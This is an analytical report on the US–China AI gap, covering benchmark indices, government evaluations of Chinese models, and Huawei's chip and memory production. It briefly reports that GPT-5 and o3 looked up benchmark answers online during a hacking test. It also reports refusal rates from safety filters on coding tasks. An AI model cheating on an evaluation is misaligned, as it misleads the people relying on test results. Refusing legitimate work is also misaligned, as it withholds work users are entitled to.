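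Epoch's own index points to a similar gap, and it is a better guide than a pseudonymous estimate made within days of the launch. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, used the index to compare the best open and closed models on 1 September. The best open model, presumably Kimi K3, was five points behind, or about 4.3 months at the usual rate. scaling01 gives Claude Fable 5 an ECI of 160. If the best closed model scored about the same, the best open model scored about 155, which is close to the unofficial figure.

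Mozilla also measured the gap without the ECI, using data from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Task length grows exponentially, so Mozilla converted the gap to months using doubling times instead of points per year. It found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models, and that the closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, so the open models were 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months behind. Their task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If that continued, they would need about three months to reach the closed models' current level, so the forward-looking gap is the shorter one on this measure.

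scaling01's trend lines are less favourable to China. They put the backward-looking gap in July at 6.1 months and showed no sign that Chinese models would ever catch up. Kimi K3 did not break the pattern either: its unofficial ECI was exactly on the Chinese trend, as thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, pointed out. On this reading, the gap had barely moved since February, and Kimi K3 looked closer mainly because it was new. The same trend method gives only 2.9 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which gives more weight to coding and to tasks of several steps.

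The best way to check whether timing explains the narrowing is to compare Chinese models when each had just been released.

| Chinese model | Date of comparison | Scale | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January, release | ECI | 5.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July, announcement | ECI, unofficial score | 4.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Release of its weights | Progress Index | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November, release of its weights | Progress Index | 2.1 |
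| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December | Progress Index | 3.1 |

All five figures count from the next American model above, the convention that gives the shorter gap. The last three are Raschka's, converted from days. They use the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis's scale for comparing models over time, and compare open-weight models with closed ones. If a Chinese company had a stronger closed model, the gap between the countries would be smaller than these three figures.

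The gap at release fell on both scales, so timing alone doesn't explain the narrowing. On the ECI, the narrowing rests on two models with wide error margins, but the best estimates in points also fell, from 7.7 in February to five in September. The evidence favours a real but modest narrowing between February and early November.

The gap then grew from 64 days, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, to 93 days on 3 December, because no open model beat it in those 29 days. Between releases, a follower's gap always grows by one day each day, so a single measurement can make the follower look closer to the frontier or further behind than it usually is.

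The ECI would probably show a larger gap for December than the Progress Index does. Kimi K3 was 3.1 months behind on the Progress Index and 4.4 on the ECI. Adding that 1.3-month difference to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day gap gives a little over four months. Because this conversion is based on only one model, three to five months is a fairer estimate than four.

The frontier also advanced faster in the autumn than in the summer. On 3 December, the frontier model on Raschka's chart was Claude Fable 5.2 with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. By Raschka's dates, the frontier took 84 days to rise from 323 points to 337 and at most 93 days to gain the next 31. These speeds are rough because one release can jump several levels at once, but they suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag was a wider gap in capability than the same lag would have been in the summer.

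Chinese models have so far taken less time to match frontier models than trend lines implied. In July scaling01 projected that they would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of about nine to 14 months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates only a point lower, on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored it on the Progress Index less than five months later. This doesn't refute the projection, which used the ECI, an index on which Chinese models have fared worse. But it suggests that extrapolating from past models underestimated the next one.

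In late November, there were new reasons to expect Chinese companies to follow the frontier more slowly. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter said that new American limits on overseas computing power could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to lengthen from six months to a year or more if it lost that computing power entirely. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, calculates that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027.

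A day after the Business Times report, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be "up to nine months". This forecast is about three times the gap Raschka measured six days later, but it is plausible. If no open model beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap on Raschka's measure would reach nine months at the start of June 2027, about when Kimi K4 would be due under the longer schedule. Smaller releases before then could stop the gap from reaching nine months. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and said its new design let a model with 750 billion parameters match others with two or three trillion.

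None of these forecasts covers the case in which the leader slows down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into what is home-grown and what comes from the United States, for example through distillation or smuggled chips. If a large part comes from the United States, a slowdown at American laboratories would also slow Chinese ones, and China would need more than three months to close a three-month gap.

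## Why do different tests disagree about the gap?

In the spring and summer of 2026, Stanford University's AI institute put the best Chinese AI models 2.7% behind the best American ones, the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put them 6% behind, and the US government put them eight months behind. The figures differ mainly because they cover different kinds of work. Chinese models come close to the American leaders in everyday answers, web design and much routine programming, but they are well behind in research mathematics, hacking and some less familiar programming tasks. Combining those results into one figure adds to the confusion.

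### What 2.7% means

Stanford's figure comes from LMArena (or Arena), a site that turns users' votes between pairs of unnamed models into scores similar to Elo ratings in chess. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led in March 2026 with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

If one model is d points ahead of another on the usual Elo scale, the share of users who should prefer it, leaving out ties, is:

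share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 39 points, about 55.6% of users with a preference would choose the American model and 44.4% the Chinese one.

The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, and it means little, because the zero on an Elo scale is as arbitrary as the ECI's. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would become 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would be 8.4%. In April, TNW (2026) compared the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023 and concluded that the gap had "collapsed". The comparison doesn't show a collapse, because percentage points on a benchmark and percentages of an Arena score are different quantities.

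Arena's past scores offer a way to convert the lead into months. In February 2025 the best American model had 1,405 points, only five more than DeepSeek's R1, so the gap widened over the following year. The top American score rose by 98 points in those 13 months, and at that rate Stanford's 2.7% gap, or 39 points, is about five months of progress. This conversion is rough, but the result is close to the six or seven months that the ECI implies for February.

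Arena can also miss differences in ability. Many everyday requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the vote depends on taste. Stanford HAI used scores that adjust for style, but voters still can't always tell whether the answer to a difficult question is correct. Stanford also cites research suggesting that companies can raise their rank by adapting models to the site.

Bloomberg Intelligence's figure is harder to interpret. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. The article mentions the benchmark LiveBench but doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. If the underlying scores are shares of tasks solved, a percentage difference is at least meaningful, because a score of zero means no tasks were solved. But the same 6% can still describe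 very different gaps. If the leader solves 80% of the tasks and the follower 75.2%, the follower fails about a quarter more often. If they solve 95% and 89.3%, the follower fails more than twice as often.

A percentage gap of this kind also tends to shrink as both models approach the maximum score on a test, even if a harder test would still separate them. This is a reason for caution about the record low of around 3% that China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

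### How the US government arrived at eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested until then, on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI (2026) reported these results:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
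|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
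| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |

GPT-5.5 led V4 by an average of 35 percentage points on the first three benchmarks and four points on the other six. V4 beat Opus 4.6, which led Arena in March, on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests.

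CAISI combined the results using a simpler version of the ECI's method, which gives each question a difficulty but no slope of its own. It weighted the five fields equally. On this scale, each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good, and it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

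The gap looked smaller on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, which by CAISI's reading put V4 level with American models that were about two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a longer lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

### Criticisms of the government's evaluation

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that three tests produce nearly all of the gap and that each has a problem. CAISI ran V4 on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the rest. It scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't check it. Brand and Lambert also criticise CAISI for having the models run commands through simple software, because developers train their models to work in richer programs such as Claude Code. They disagree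 about the true gap, though, as Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does.

CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw any results, which is a good reason to doubt that it picked tests on which V4 would do badly. It is also unsurprising that a few tests account for most of the gap, because all three models scored at least 90% on four of the other six, leaving little room for their scores to differ.

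CAISI's next evaluation helps test the more technical complaints. In July it assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. It reported a directly measured score on the hacking benchmark, left out ARC-AGI-2, and used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, which raised those scores by 5% to 10%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The gap was therefore about six months, shorter than V4's but still much longer than Z.ai implied when it placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

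The complaint about software is plausible, but it matters for the gap only if simple software handicaps Chinese models more than American ones. Moonshot AI reports that its Kimi K3 model scored 67.5 on the programming benchmark DeepSWE in the company's own program and 67.3 in a minimal one, which suggests that the effect can be tiny. This is one model on one benchmark, and Moonshot also warns that K3 can become unstable in software that doesn't give the model back its earlier reasoning.

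A more basic doubt is whether the statistical methods suit AI models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which the standard methods were designed. An examination board may have thousands of pupils, whereas CAISI had 35 models. The same problem affects the ECI, so agreement between the two scales is weaker confirmation than it seems.

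Critics also question CAISI's independence. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap while CAISI showed a widening one. CAISI's mandate gives some grounds for this suspicion, since NIST describes the center as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had removed two of CAISI's leaders and that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments.

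A motive doesn't show that a score is wrong, and CAISI publishes enough of its scores and methods for others to look for errors. The greater risk is selective publication, which outsiders can't detect from the published reports. The evaluations of V4 and GLM-5.2 are still among the best evidence on Chinese models, but the estimated gap of "about eight months" applies to only one model on one set of tests.

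### Kimi K3 and its 35 results

Test results for Kimi K3 showed the same disagreement within days of its launch in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model ranked first in Arena for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). In Arena's general text ranking, it was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

Moonshot published 35 results of its own. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The totals hide large differences between Moonshot's four categories:

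| Category | Results | K3 beat Opus 4.8 | K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol | K3 beat Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Agentic work | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 30 | 19 | 12 |

Of the 35 results, 24 come from vision tests and agentic tests, in which the model uses tools to complete tasks of several steps, such as searching the web or filling in a spreadsheet. Only three come from reasoning, K3's weakest category. If Moonshot had reported 12 results for reasoning and three for vision, and K3 had won the same share of each, it would have beaten GPT-5.6 Sol on 14 or 15 of the 35, fewer than half.

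A count of wins also doesn't show how large each win was. K3's 34.8 to 34.7 win over Fable 5 on a spreadsheet benchmark counts as much as its 42 to 35 win on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks. Five tests count twice because Moonshot ran them both with and without tools. Three of the others are Moonshot's own tests.

The selection left out a good deal. scaling01 found no tests of long documents, cybersecurity, biology or serious mathematics, and none of how many tokens a model needs to reach an answer. Later results filled some of these gaps:

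- **Research mathematics:** K3 solved about 39% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, where some OpenAI and Anthropic models come close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.
- **Research physics:** On the benchmark CritPt, K3 scored 23.4 against 32.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, in a longer table that Moonshot AI published later.
- **Long documents:** In the same table, K3 came first on AA-LCR with 74.7, ahead of GPT-5.5 on 74.3 and Fable 5 on 70.0.
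- **Hacking:** K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 software flaws, while the strongest American models managed it on 20 on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The British and American institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable models. The evaluation was preliminary and covered only hacking, so it doesn't show how capable K3 is in general.

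Moonshot's omissions therefore hid some serious weaknesses, but the long-document result was a strength. The headline that America's lead had gone was a stronger claim than Moonshot made. Moonshot admitted that K3 trailed the best American models overall, and its table is consistent with that.

### Public tests and leaked answers

Developers can train models towards public tests, and the tests' questions and answers can also leak into the training data and be memorized. Both effects would make Chinese models look better on public tests than on private ones, and at first sight CAISI's two software benchmarks show this pattern. V4 was seven percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 34 points behind on the private PortBench.

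However, American models show a similar pattern. Opus 4.6 was two points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 18 behind on the private one. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one, almost the same as V4's 74% and 44%. Much of the difference must arise because PortBench better separates strong models from weaker ones, whichever country they come from. V4 also did badly on the hacking benchmark, which is public.

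K3 is another counterexample. AA-Briefcase is a private test of office work, in which models turn thousands of files into spreadsheets, presentations and other documents. K3 scored 1,543 points, second only to Fable 5's 1,574 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Since Moonshot could not have trained on the questions, K3's skill at office work appears to be real.

Leaked answers affect American models too. When CAISI examined how models had solved the hacking benchmark Cybench, it caught OpenAI's GPT-5 finding answers online three times and OpenAI's o3 once. It found no such cases among the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked. The evidence supports trusting private tests more than public ones, but not attributing every good Chinese score to leaked answers.

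### Effort, cost and safety filters

A model's score depends on how long it is allowed to work. Moonshot ran K3 at its highest effort setting, and on AA-Briefcase the model took nearly an hour per task. CAISI gave every model the same token budget on its programming and hacking tests, which makes the results comparable but may cut off a model that works slowly. A third option is to limit every model to the same dollar cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost per Intelligence Index task at $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8.

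By that standard, K3 costs about the same as Sol and much less than Opus 4.8. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.04 an attempt, could try a task 26 times for the price of one attempt by Sol. Repeated attempts help when a program can check the answer, as in much software work, but they help little with a problem the model can't solve at all.

Safety filters also affected the scores in Moonshot's tests, to K3's advantage. When Fable 5 refused a request, the software passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8. This happened on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test that K3 won. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filter stopped ten of 80 tasks, and Sol scored 64.8 to K3's 72.9. If the score is the share of tasks solved and those ten counted as failures, Sol solved about 74% of the tasks it could attempt.

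Unlike Moonshot, the British and American institutes tested American models with their system-level filters switched off. That is the right way to find out what a model can do, but Moonshot's method is closer to what a customer gets, because the public versions of the American models have the filters on.

### Strong models that the public can't use

CAISI's July evaluation shows how much a withheld model can change the gap. It included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. That was 19 points behind GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model in the table, and 36 behind Mythos Preview. On PortBench, Mythos Preview made almost no difference to the gap, scoring 80.1 to GPT-5.5's 78.0.

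The timing of releases can matter as much. Anthropic launched Fable 5 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. If K3 had come out in early June, before Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model would have been Opus 4.8, which K3 beat on 30 of 35 results. Many people would have concluded that a Chinese company had overtaken Anthropic, even though Anthropic already had Mythos Preview.

scaling01 argues that this explains much of K3's apparent success, because American companies were withholding their strongest models while the law on releasing them was uncertain. The argument has some force, and it fits Altman's claim in October about OpenAI's best unreleased model. But scaling01 only presumes that such models were finished in July, and Chinese companies may have had unreleased models too. For someone choosing a model to use, the released ones are the right comparison. For judging which country's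 laboratories are ahead, they probably understate the American lead, most of all in hacking, where companies have the strongest reason to hold a model back.

### Which tasks are near the frontier

The strongest evidence for "near the frontier" comes from front-end web development. K3 scored 1,679 on Arena's ranking for it and Fable 5 scored 1,631, so users should prefer K3's work about 57% of the time. The evidence is also good for optimising code for AI chips, searching the web, reading documents and doing office work. People or programs can check the results of all these tasks fairly quickly. School competition mathematics is weaker evidence because the leading models from both countries now answer almost every question correctly.

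Chinese models are behind in research-level mathematics and physics, hacking and abstract puzzles. In programming, they are close at repairing faults in existing software but well behind at rewriting whole programs in another language, at least on CAISI's test. Factual reliability may be another weakness, since K3 made up answers more often than its predecessor did, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

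Some Chinese experts make a similar distinction. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic abilities and sometimes better in Chinese, but weaker in difficult reasoning and tool use. K3's agentic results suggest that he underestimated Chinese models' tool use.

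Most of these results came after Altman's February interview, when Chinese companies had not yet released V4, GLM-5.2 or K3. But the gap was already uneven in 2025, when CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models and found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. By July 2026, K3 had closed much of the gap in software, but the strongest American models were still far ahead in hacking.

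## Where do Chinese companies lead and trail in chips, electricity and robots?

Chinese companies trail American ones by much more in AI chips than in AI models, but China is well ahead of the United States in new power stations, factory robots and electric cars. In 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. In 2025, Chinese factories installed about nine times as many industrial robots as American ones. Altman's remark about the technology stack and "many fields" is broad enough to cover both chips and robots.

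### From design to finished accelerator

An AI accelerator is a package of several pieces of silicon. A company such as Nvidia or Huawei designs the logic die, which does the arithmetic. A foundry then uses patterned light to print the circuits onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that store a model's parameters and feed them to the logic die. A packaging company mounts the logic and memory side by side on an interposer, a base with thousands of tiny wires that connect them.

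Lithography mainly limits how powerful each chip can be. The finest circuits need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, China's leading foundry, uses older machines and has to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and causes more errors. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this lead of about two to one until at least 2030.

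Manufacturing defects also affect the design. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. In Epoch's example, 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work.

This helps explain why Huawei used smaller logic dies in the Ascend 950 than in its predecessor, the Ascend 910C. The 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the defect rate in Epoch's example, 18% of the larger dies would work, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, which Huawei obtained by getting round export controls, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

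### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. The table compares them with Nvidia's H100, which is two generations old, and its B300. A petaflop (PFLOP) is a million billion operations. Both companies quote separate speeds for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
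|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shipments | Early 2026 | Planned for late 2026 | 2022 | 2025 |
| 8-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 1 | 1 | 2 | About 5 |
| 4-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 2 | 2 | Not supported | 13.5 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 144 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 4 | 3.4 | 8 |

Huawei's newest chip has half the 8-bit speed of a chip Nvidia started shipping in 2022, so Epoch puts Huawei about four years behind. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, but has only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT version.

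Bandwidth matters most when a model is writing its answer, because the chip has to read the parameters again for every token. The B300 reads 8 TB a second, so it can go through a model with 40 billion one-byte parameters 200 times a second and give a single user at most 200 tokens a second. The 950PR's limit would be 40. Bandwidth matters less when the model is reading the user's prompt, because the chip can process many tokens each time it goes through the parameters. Huawei therefore designed the 950PR for reading prompts and gave it slower memory that is easier to obtain.

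Epoch also compared value for money, assuming prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same bandwidth per dollar. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei has since raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. At that price, and if the B300 still costs $40,000, the B300 offers about 6.3 times as much arithmetic and 1.9 times as much bandwidth per dollar. This comparison is rough, because Huawei's price includes other components on the card and Nvidia's price may also have changed.

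Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips through one fast network, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. A system planned for the end of 2026 would link 8,192 chips, arranged in eight pods of 16 racks with 64 chips per rack, but data travelling between distant chips would have to share connections that may be congested. The design suits models that divide their work among many small specialised parts. Epoch considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well they perform.

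Software widens the gap in practice, because Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is much more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Epoch says DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

Huawei is improving quickly. In September 2026 it presented a faster timetable, but Somala and Bye (2026) judged it still too slow to catch Nvidia by 2030 in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. The next chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Its bandwidth would slightly exceed that of Nvidia's B300, but Nvidia's Rubin already reaches 22 TB/s.

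### Memory limits production

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's manufacturing capacity would soon stop limiting how many Ascend chips Huawei could produce. The research firm estimated that Huawei's chips needed at most 20,000 wafers a month, while SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers by the end of that year and 60,000 in 2026. However, SMIC's older machines make each Ascend chip weaker.

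HBM does. Three companies dominate the market, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, and American rules have restricted sales of HBM to China since the end of 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, using memory from four sources:

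| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Only 16% of the chips in this estimate, or 240,000, use Chinese HBM, and even that may be too high. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's output of computing power would fall by about a seventh.

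Other reports also point to a shortage. Huawei raised its prices by 20% to 50% in two months, and its rival Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. By November, Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM (Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*). The Chinese memory maker CXMT reported third-quarter revenue of 118.7 billion yuan, seven times as much as a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). But the company attributed the growth to more production and higher prices for ordinary memory, so it is not evidence of success with HBM.

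Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, roughly four times as many as Huawei, and its chips are on average more than six times as powerful. Epoch measures total output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same arithmetic speed. Nvidia's output comes to 23 million H100-equivalents, 26 times Huawei's 880,000. These figures are model estimates, but even at the end of Epoch's range that favours Huawei, the company's output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

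The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, describes an even larger gap. It says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures. A hundredfold increase would take Huawei from 880,000 to 88 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch expects Nvidia to make just under 100 million in 2028. The claim is plausible only for chips with Chinese HBM, where Nvidia's lead in 2026 is nearly 200 to one.

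More memory will help Huawei, but not enough to catch Nvidia. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from 2.7 times to nine times, because its chips are improving faster. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028. If it also smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch considers implausible, it would reach 11%.

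Huawei is doing better in China. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips and Nvidia's share fell below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Export controls and pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips contributed, so Chinese companies' gain in market share is weak evidence of their chips' quality.

### How much computing power does each country have?

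Huawei's output understates China's resources, because Chinese companies also use other Chinese chips, Nvidia chips bought legally or smuggled in, and rented chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds these up:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 |
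| Total | About 2.8 million |

The total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch had counted worldwide. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A colleague who worked backwards from the computing needs of Chinese models reached about the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on rough assumptions.

Remote access is both the largest and the most uncertain part. Excluding it, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own territory, or 9% of the world total. This fits Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts China's share of the computing power sold since 2022 at about 10% and America's at 72%. The two estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk uses Epoch's figures for many of the chips.

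Smuggling could change the Chinese total considerably. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled up to the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median is about 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run more than a million of them. That is well above both medians but within Epoch's range, and it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

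The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China by Epoch's figures, and the gap is growing. America took 78% of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, according to the same article, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

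Google owns about five million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. ChinaTalk's highest estimate for all Chinese companies combined is lower. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei is likely to make in the whole year.

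### Training compute and the shortage Chinese developers describe

A country's total is a poor guide to how much computing power goes into a single model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, about 16 times the 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025.

Epoch labels the Kimi figure "likely" and the GPT-5 figure "speculative". The ratio would be about five if GPT-5's true total were a third of the estimate, and 47 if it were three times the estimate. The ratio also depends on which Chinese model is compared. GPT-5's estimate is only 4.4 times that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which is a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and nine or ten times that of GLM-5 by the rule of thumb.

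GPT-5 used 16 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking but scored only about five points higher on the ECI, a lead of about four months at the usual rate of progress. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored only 147.42, although Epoch speculatively estimates that it used more than seven times GPT-5's training compute. Data, methods and training goals also matter.

China also has enough chips for much larger training runs than Moonshot's. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), can in theory carry out 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second. A training run that used 30% of that, a common level of efficiency, would perform about 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations a day. At that rate, the site could match the training compute of Kimi K2 Thinking in one day and that of GPT-5 in 16 days. With 16-bit numbers, each would take twice as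 long. Huawei's immature software would probably slow training down, and other customers need the chips.

The chip shortage therefore mainly limits the experiments laboratories do before a final training run and their capacity to serve users afterwards. These uses need far more computing power than the final run itself, and China's supply is divided among many companies.

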